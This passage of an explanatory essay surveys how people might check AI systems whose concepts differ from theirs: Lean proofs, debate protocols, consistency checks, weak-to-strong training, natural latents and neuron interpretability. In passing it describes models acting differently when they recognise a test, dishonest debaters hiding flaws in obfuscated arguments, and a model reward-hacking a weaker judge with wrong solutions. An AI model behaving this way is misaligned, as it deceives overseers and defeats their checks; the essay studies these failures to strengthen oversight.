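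The calculation also holds only if later cases resemble those in the trial. A model that chooses its own actions might, unlike a molecule, behave differently if it recognises a test. Simulated trials can be run by the million, but a design can exploit the simulation, as some of Urania's gravitational-wave detectors did.

People must also be able to observe the outcome. The vault's owner could watch three million days of video showing the diamond in place and still not know whether the system would let a thief replace it with a perfect fake.

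### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof covers every case, so it doesn't depend on a sample. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write both a statement and its proof. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* explains that people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. The check doesn't require knowing why a step is useful. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however strange the argument is, unless the kernel has a bug.

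On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose a, b and c can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting past 2 starts again at 0. The rules are b = a + 1, c = b + 1 and a = c + 2. If a is 0, then b is 1 and c is 2, but the last rule then requires a to be 1. Starting with a = 1 or a = 2 also leads to a contradiction, so at most two of the three rules can hold at once.

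You can easily check whether all the rules in such a puzzle can hold together by trying each value for one unknown and following the rules from there. The conjecture is about puzzles where they can't all hold. According to it, distinguishing a puzzle where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where at most 1% can is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, provided the unknowns can take enough different values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) states more loosely that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if you would accept a poor approximation.

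*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, said that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, could not read its proof without help from AI. She described the proof's main construction as a completely new code, "not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing out a value at great length so that someone can test it by looking in only a few places.

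*What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the construction in more technical detail. The new code comes with a test that makes small random changes. These hardly ever affect a correctly written value, but they disrupt other strings enough for an existing theorem to handle them. Much of the surrounding argument was already known, and the Lean version re-proves several major earlier theorems from scratch.

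When OpenAI released the proof, the code was a good candidate for a machine-only concept. Mathematicians may need months or years to understand it, but people can already use the result. For example, a computer scientist can use the theorem to help determine whether a better approximation method could exist for certain problems, without having heard of the new code.

### Reading the statement

Lean checks the proof of the statement that somebody typed, which may differ from the one they had in mind. To rely on the result, a person has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who doesn't know this convention could easily misread a theorem that involves subtraction.

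Sometimes a reader needs to read very little. Another result in the release limits where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of primes, can equal zero. The paper runs to 199 pages, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. The Unique Games formalisation has 475 files, and its statement must define what counts as a puzzle and as an efficient procedure. A reader must understand those ideas but can ignore the new code, which appears only in the proof.

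In less developed fields, even the definitions may be new. Claude wrote the formalisation that accompanies *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), and had to write the definitions too because no established library covered the subject. The paper reports that a human inspected these definitions but cautions that they could still contain errors.

By October 10, 42% of OpenAI's results had complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this check "needs human experts to read the Lean code". Some of the formal statements looked weaker to him than the papers' claims. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers because of a misplaced minus sign,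 and it warned in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

Software can make it easier to compare a Lean theorem with the result it formalizes. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) displays each assumption in the theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper, so an author can check them one at a time without reading the proofs. For one of its test papers, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired.

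### Goals that are hard to state exactly

Even a simple goal is easy to state badly. Suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and will probably notice this gap because they already understand sorting.

Writing a formal statement that molecule 417 won't harm the patient would be far harder, because somebody would have to define harm and describe the human body in mathematical terms. A proof would then show that the molecule is safe in that mathematical model, and only experiments could show how closely the model matches real patients. Narrower claims are more realistic. For instance, engineers could prove that a drug pump's software never sets the dose above five milligrams an hour, and then test whether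 the pump delivers that dose.

Many tasks also have unwritten rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system carrying out a social science research project. The system shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one, but the instructions may not mention this. Checking such work takes human judgement, and a full review could be difficult even for an expert.

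### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to make an AI model's answer easier to judge. Two AI models argue about the answer, a human or a weaker model decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. If one debater lies, the other can win by pointing to the part of the argument where the lie is easiest to see.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a long, complicated change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which calls on a library of existing code. The model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company uses a different version of the library.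 The judge can settle the dispute by looking up which version the company uses, without understanding the rest of the program.

The judge may need to read remarkably little. In a method analysed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation. The other, Bob, points to a step he considers wrong. For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most

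log₂(s) + 3

bits. With about a million steps, Bob's pointer takes 20 bits. The judge also reads the result Alice gave for that step and its two inputs, one bit each, which makes 23 bits in all.

According to a theorem in the 2018 debate proposal, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible. PSPACE contains the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. They include working out who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly.

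### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Alice, the dishonest debater, can break a false claim into a thousand sub-claims that are all very hard to check. Her opponent Bob may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one sub-claim is wrong, but he can't find which one, so Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose spontaneously in early debate experiments.

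In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, and Alice must pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the flaw is hidden so well that neither of them can find it, Alice can't reliably show that his probabilities are wrong, so Bob wins.

But Bob can also defeat correct arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, although Alice could hardly call any single estimate unreasonable. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. If she can't find one, the method rejects her claim as the safer option. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

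Li and colleagues found a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if a majority of 99 published papers correctly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If at most 49 actually do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has a 96% chance of finding a mistake by checking ten of them at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

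Each paper may start a further debate with its own sub-claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim at the third level in one run out of 64. About 190 runs would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. That is a lot of debates, but with 99 sub-claims in each debate, checking everything would mean examining almost a million claims.

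Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees success only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can use people's answers but can't examine how they reach them.

### Debates with real judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain over training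 without a critic is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop.

The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured longer critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, and a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judges tended to summarise the critique without verifying it. A critic might, for example, give an input on which a program fails, which the judge can check without understanding how the program works. Further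 rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

Debate has also helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of the public. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is encouraging, but the debate group started below chance (50%) and finished only a little above it. Weaker models had mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be noise.

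The advantage may also shrink as models improve. In earlier work that Elasky and colleagues cite, debate worked better than three other forms of oversight when the gap between overseer and model was the same, but all four succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

### When the judge lacks the deciding concept

Suppose a debate about molecule 417 comes down to whether a patch on its surface has the property that feature 2306 detects, and the judge doesn't know what that property is. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists good human input among the things a safety argument still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

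The judge could still settle what the model calculated. If Alice says the network gave the molecule a score of 9.7 and Bob disagrees, he can point to one multiplication for the judge to check. That establishes the score but not whether a high score means the molecule is safe.

The debaters might instead cite evidence that the judge can assess. Alice could claim that 90 of the 100 proteins with feature 2306 neutralised a toxin in the laboratory, and Bob could point to a record that she has misreported. The judge then needs to read only that record, which would make a large body of test results easier to check. This approach still has the same limits as any outcome test. Molecule 417 could be one of the exceptions or cause a harm that nobody measured.

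Alice could also try to explain the concept. If the models are only slightly ahead of the judge, a patient explanation may be enough, and people could use each generation of models to help them judge the next. But the judge then has to learn the concept, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Learning it is also harder when one of the two debaters teaching it may be lying.

Some concepts could be too large for a judge to learn but still be partly open to debate. The imaginary storm warning, for example, depends on ten thousand weather stations. If a false warning required at least 100 wrong readings, Bob could check about 300 stations at random and have a 95% chance of finding a wrong reading. The judge can compare a reading with the instrument, but can't tell from one station whether the model gives it the right weight. Testing the weights requires checking the accuracy of many forecasts.

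A judge who can't assess the claim that decides a debate can reject it, and perhaps lose a useful drug, or side with the more convincing debater. The second option is risky. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side used them.

### Contradictions among a model's answers

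People can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the right answer. Chess is symmetrical from left to right except for castling, so if neither side can still castle, a position and its mirror image are equally good for White. Suppose a program estimates White's chance of winning at 80% in one and 30% in the other. These estimates differ by 50 percentage points, so at least one must be wrong by 25 or more. Someone who knows the rules but plays badly can find this error, even in a program that beats every grandmaster.

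In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) checked a strong chess program for contradictions and found that it gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards. They also checked forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which can't happen because a record changes only when someone beats it. Another model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the person's record.

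The reviewer must know which changes should affect the answer. If a model works from the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, rotating the molecule shouldn't change its score, but reflecting it often should, because a mirror-image molecule can have quite different effects in the body. A reviewer who applied the chess rule that mirror images should score the same would report an error where the model was right. For a concept like feature 2306, biologists might know only a few such rules, and those might not test the part of the concept they don't understand.

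A model can also be consistent and wrong. A chess program that calls every position a draw would pass the mirror test, and a sufficiently thorough human simulator could keep all its false answers in agreement. Consistency checks are therefore much better at exposing errors than at showing that there are none. They are also easy to run at scale, since a computer can generate millions of mirrored positions and compare the results without human judgment.

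### Weak supervisors and strong students

The previous methods check what a model produces. Another option is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that its own judgements turn out better than those it was trained on. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with language models. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a roughly GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

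To measure this, researchers compare the student with a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap.

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: the labels bring out features that the student already has from earlier training. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one cat photograph in five at random. A student that already represents cats can fit most of the labels with that feature, and the mistakes follow no pattern it could learn as easily. In the same way, rough labels from biologists might lead a protein model to use feature 2306, even though the biologists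 lack the concept it represents.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If the supervisor calls every cat in the snow a fox, the student can learn to do the same. More labels don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites experiments with language models in which too many labels eventually wiped out the student's advantage. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and warns that improvements on familiar comparisons may not carry over to different ones.

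Several recent methods try to keep only the labels that are likely to be right. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects reliable examples for training models that grade steps of biological reasoning. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label is correct, and removes the labels rated unreliable. A student model trained on the remaining labels can then supervise a stronger student, and in the paper's experiments the gains grew as this process was repeated.

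Nobody can read a human supervisor's activations this way. The venom laboratory could ask its biologists how confident they are, or keep only the labels that several of them agree on. But this would tend to remove the proteins that puzzle them, which are where a concept that only the model has would be most useful.

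## How far the concepts of capable models will differ from ours

If feature 2306 were the protein model's only unfamiliar concept, the venom laboratory could spend a year learning it and check everything else in ordinary biological terms. If most of the model's concepts were like 2306, teaching them would take far too long, and a concept bottleneck would exclude nearly everything the model had learned. A reporter that answers questions in human terms would also face a severe ontology mismatch. Researchers disagree about whether such concepts will be rare or common, especially in AI systems much more capable than people.

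### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects AI concepts to be extremely different from ours. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought this was probably true even of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and that researchers who could read all its numbers would still find little that translated into human thinking.

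In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to whether a capable AI would share our concepts. Wentworth defends the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world is structured so that very different minds end up with roughly the same concepts. Trees, for example, have trunks, roots and leaves, and they burn. A concept of trees would help a person, a computer or an alien predict one of these properties from the others. Wentworth gives a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and the AI would not share our concepts.

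Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that if human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful AI's ontology, people could not give it instructions that it would represent as they meant them. An AI that aimed to keep humans alive would preserve whatever its own nearest concept covered, which might not include us. Wentworth thinks 99% would then be a reasonable estimate of the chance of disaster. An extremely long translation would be nearly as bad, because engineers would have to get every detail right.

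In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand." For a mathematician, a clever three-line argument may be easy and checking ten thousand cases hopeless, while the reverse may be true for a computer. An AI might have no general notion of difficulty, only separate categories for how well each of seven methods works on a problem. Yudkowsky also counts human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective, so if he is right, the concepts that matter most for safety will differ the most from ours.

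One reply in the same discussion is that an AI that has to predict people needs to represent what they value, whatever its own goals are, because human values are facts about its surroundings, much like electrons. This seems right for systems that deal with people all day. Overseers could then look for that representation inside the model, though knowing what people value would not make the AI share those values. It is also unclear exactly which concepts count as "reflective". The discussion gives "marriage" as an example of a non-reflective concept, but after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say that two people had never been married while their neighbours say they had.

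### More than one path to superhuman ability

A popular view of how models' concepts change with ability comes from a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, used in the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* According to the chart, weak models rely on confused concepts that people find hard to interpret. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, and beyond that point they become unfamiliar again. If this is right, people would at least understand AI systems about as capable as they are.

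Critics object that the chart puts all useful concepts on one path from subhuman to superhuman. Concepts can differ in many ways besides being better or worse. For example, a system might have an animal category much like "bird" that leaves out the ostrich and includes the platypus. A system with thousands of slightly odd categories like this might predict the world as well as a person does without ever having used human concepts, and could then surpass us.

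Defenders of natural abstraction answer that most odd categories lead to worse predictions. Ostriches have feathers and platypuses have fur, so a system that groups them together should eventually correct the category if it learns about enough animals. These defenders blame narrow training for the strange concepts of image classifiers, one of which mistook dark shiny stone for a sea lion. Those networks only had to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories, and shortcuts were often good enough.

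If all learners developed concepts along a single path, a weak network should make roughly the mistakes of a small child. But image classifiers have often distinguished dog breeds no child could name while making errors that a child wouldn't. This is evidence against a single path, at least for narrowly trained systems.

The answer may also depend on the kind of concept. The essay on alien concepts argues that perceptual concepts, such as "dog" and "round", are unlikely to become stranger as AI improves, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It predicts much more change in theoretical concepts, since people keep replacing their own. Our physics is very different from that of the ancient Greeks, though our idea of a dog is much the same. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent specialised concepts for their own activities, as people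 invented the pawn for chess, a concept nobody would have thought of without the game.

The essay therefore predicts alien concepts in fundamental physics, where Yudkowsky expects the most agreement. Both could be right if AI systems share the concepts of existing human physics, such as the electron, but develop different ones where human theories are incomplete. Proteins bind toxins through physical processes that biologists only partly understand, so both views are compatible with something like feature 2306.

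### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly alien ontology makes no sense. His 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* starts from the premise that a creature with a set of concepts must use them to describe the world, and that its descriptions must be mostly true. To say that one of its sentences is true, we have to say what would make it true, for example that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white, and this gives us a translation. If none of the creature's noises can be translated, we have no grounds for calling them descriptions.

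Davidson thought that even partial differences between concepts were hard to establish. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl. Both kinds of boat have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may use the word differently or may have misjudged the position of the mast. You can choose between these explanations only by assuming that you agree about most other things, so identifying a difference in concepts requires broad agreement.

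Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, even with patient explanation. If a philosopher among them used Davidson's argument to conclude that they could grasp every concept, the conclusion would be false. There may likewise be concepts that ordinary adults cannot grasp, without their being able to tell.

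AI also provides a kind of evidence that Davidson's argument leaves out. He thought we could recognise a creature's success in describing the world only by translating what it said. But anyone can see that AlphaZero wins, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein model's candidates bind. We can therefore have good reason to think that a network tracks something real before we can say what that thing is. Davidson might answer that winning games shows skill and not thought. Even if he is right, the venom laboratory still needs to know what the skill depends on.

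His argument is strongest against the claim that nothing in an AI's ontology would translate. It doesn't show that a translation would be short enough to use, or that anything we failed to translate would be unimportant.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn the dispute into a mathematical question about latents, the variables that a model uses to explain its data but doesn't observe directly. Suppose a person and a machine make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the person can be sure, without knowing what the machine's latent is, that their own can be recovered from it.

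Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call the person's latent L and the machine's M. The theorem assumes that the two agree on this division, and makes two further assumptions:

- Agreed predictions: the person and the machine assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once you know L, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, and the same is true once you know M. Each latent therefore accounts for the whole connection between the two parts.

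The person gets the guarantee if L can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. A latent that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is called a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose M has some particular value, and you work out L twice, once from X₁ and once from X₂. By mediation, the two parts are now independent, so the two results are independent as well. By redundancy, they always match. Suppose L could still be either 0 or 1, with a probability p of being 1. Two independent results would then differ with probability

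2p(1 − p),

which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. So once M is fixed, L is fixed too, and anyone who knew M could in principle calculate L.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two small regions, some distance apart, of a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. Each region has so many molecules that we can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one, which satisfies redundancy. The molecules also collide so chaotically that, once we know the temperature, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting the other's, which satisfies mediation. A machine might describe the gas with variables that physicists wouldn't recognise, but if those variables explain why the two regions are alike, we can recover the temperature from them.

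In practice the conditions hold only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem still works if the errors are small. In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. She starts out considering every possible bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, because once she knows it, the first batch gives her no more information about the second. The majority side is nearly redundant, since it differs between the two batches only about 2% of the time, almost always because the coin is close to fair.

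Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the majority in the first by 0.058 bits on average. According to the theorem, the uncertainty left once you know a mediating latent is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore nearly determine which side the coin favours, whether it expresses the bias as a percentage, as betting odds or in a form nobody has thought of.

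No weaker condition would give this guarantee. The machine's latent could be a complete copy of X₁, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows all of X₁ can't learn anything more from it. The person can be sure of recovering L from this machine only if L can be calculated from X₁ alone. Another machine's latent could be a copy of X₂, so L must also be calculable from X₂ alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

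### When there is no natural latent

Now suppose Carol flips the coin only once in each batch. The two flips still match two times out of three, because a coin that lands heads once probably favours heads. But no natural latent exists. Neither flip determines the other, so anything you can work out with certainty from either flip alone must be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the flips tend to match. One machine could use the first flip as its latent and another could use the second. They would make identical predictions, but nobody could calculate either latent from the other.

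An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read from each of the two parts of the data and accounts for the whole connection between them. Without one, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and two minds could predict the same things without sharing a concept. They might still share one because they have similar brains or learned from the same teacher.

Even where natural latents exist, the guarantee is only that a person's natural concepts can be recovered from the machine's. The machine may have other concepts that can't be recovered from the person's. The guarantee also doesn't provide the translation or limit its length. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

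The assumption that the person and the machine make the same predictions is even more restrictive, because a machine-only concept matters most when it lets the machine predict something that people can't. But they need to agree only about the two parts of the data, so the theorem may still apply to familiar subjects. It also implies that a natural latent can be a machine-only concept only where people predict less well than the machine or can't fully explain a connection. Suppose feature 2306 were a natural latent for two sets of measurements. If biologists could predict both sets as well as the model and fully explain why they were related, their existing concepts would already determine 2306.

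Wentworth and Lorell suggest that AI systems will often use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that can explain a connection, and a system with limited capacity has reason to store no more. This is an intuition, not part of the theorem, so it has to be tested on real networks.

### Convergence between networks

In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that as language models and image models became more capable, the representations of the two kinds became more alike. They suggested that both were converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's belief in a perfect world behind appearances.

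Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. The standard test gives an image model 1,024 pictures and a language model their captions, then compares how the two models arrange the items. More capable models usually represent each item with more numbers, and with many numbers and few items, some similarity scores rise even for unrelated representations. Capable models also tend to have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, these models have more chances of a lucky match.

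Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They then found the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and calculated

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

counting any negative result as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a calibrated score of 0.17, so the large model's advantage was an illusion.

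They applied this to 204 pairs of models. One widely used score compares the similarities among all the items at once. Calibration lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score measures only how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Unrelated models would share about 1% of them, regardless of the models' width. This score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on one overall arrangement.

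*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, disputes the contrast between local and global agreement. It points out that the local score ignored distances while the global ones depended on them. To get a global score without distances, the researchers linked all 1,024 items in the shortest possible network for each model and counted how many of the 1,023 links two models shared. This score also increased with ability after calibration, and it ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order as the local score did (a rank correlation of 0.968).

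A further test required the models to agree on distances too. A tolerant rule cut the credit for a shared link by about 9% if its length differed by 10% between models, and both scores stayed above 80% of their earlier values. A strict rule gave such a link almost no credit, and both scores fell below 6% of their earlier values. The models therefore seem to agree much more about which things belong together than about how far apart those things are, both locally and globally.

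The global score may depend more on local structure than its name suggests. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links must make up at least half of the total, so a close match with the local score is not very surprising.

Agreement about neighbours is encouraging evidence in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Wentworth, because sharing the concept "dog" depends more on grouping dogs together than on exactly how far they are from wolves. But these studies compared networks only with one another, and all the networks were trained on pictures and text that people chose to produce, so they may have converged on human habits rather than the structure of the world. An average over 1,024 everyday items would also hardly change if one model had a few concepts that no other model shared.

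### Deep layers in a chess network

The chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is the best-known case of a model that seems to use human concepts less in its later layers. It learned to predict the evaluations of a conventional chess program. Probes detected human concepts easily in its early layers but did little better than guessing in the deep ones.

At least some of what is unfamiliar in the deep layers is probably habits that work only in ordinary chess, much like the shortcuts of the image classifiers. A better understanding of chess than ours should also help in Chess960, which has almost the same rules, but the network's Elo rating drops there from about 2750 to something closer to an amateur's. Human grandmasters also play worse without their memorised openings, but they don't fall to amateur level.

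### Neurons in language models

Work on language models in the autumn of 2026 suggests that their concepts are more familiar. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

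Some neurons look stranger than they are because of how they develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Shone and Dunlap describe another that seems to combine hacking with the Bible. It contributes the name "John" to the output, whether the text is about the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model, unlike the chess concepts that faded with depth.

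At least in image networks, larger size seems to make concepts finer but not stranger. Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have a single neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many specific cars. But people had chosen the categories these networks were learning, so the result is weak evidence about which concepts a system would form if it had to find its own.

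Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons were good enough to make predictions. A judge model that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and filled in values that another model had estimated from the description alone, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons combine unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports studying neurons directly, since it found neurons to be as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

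Interpretability results call for some caution, because the tools can make meaningless patterns look meaningful. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They point out that probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A description that predicts how a neuron will behave on new text, as in the work of Tigges and colleagues, is better evidence than one that only sounds right.

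Even if every neuron has a simple job, people may not be able to follow what thousands of them do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

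The neurons nobody understands also deserve attention, even though they make up only 2 to 4% of the total. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so that share is tens of thousands. Some of them may be unimportant, but if the model has any machine-only concepts, these neurons are an obvious place to look.

### What would settle the question

We should expect language models to share most human concepts, because they learn by predicting what people write. Predicting how an argument about betrayal continues requires some grasp of what people mean by betrayal. The neuron studies are therefore good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 but weak evidence about AI in general. But developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any method that works, whether or not a person would recognise it. The new code in the Unique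 Games proof shows that language models can produce ideas that experts find alien, though the model expressed this one in human mathematics.

A decisive test would extend the experiment by Tigges and colleagues from single neurons to whole models. Researchers could replace the activity of every neuron with values estimated from its description, then see which abilities survive. If a model could still hold an ordinary conversation but could no longer solve problems that no person had solved, the lost ability would depend on something the descriptions had missed. If the gap between the two abilities grew with each generation of models, even as the descriptions improved, Yudkowsky would be right about the abilities that matter most. If both abilities survived, he would be wrong about these models. Researchers could test his narrower claim separately by comparing how well probes for reflective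 concepts, such as "easy to understand", and physical ones, such as "electron", work on unfamiliar material.

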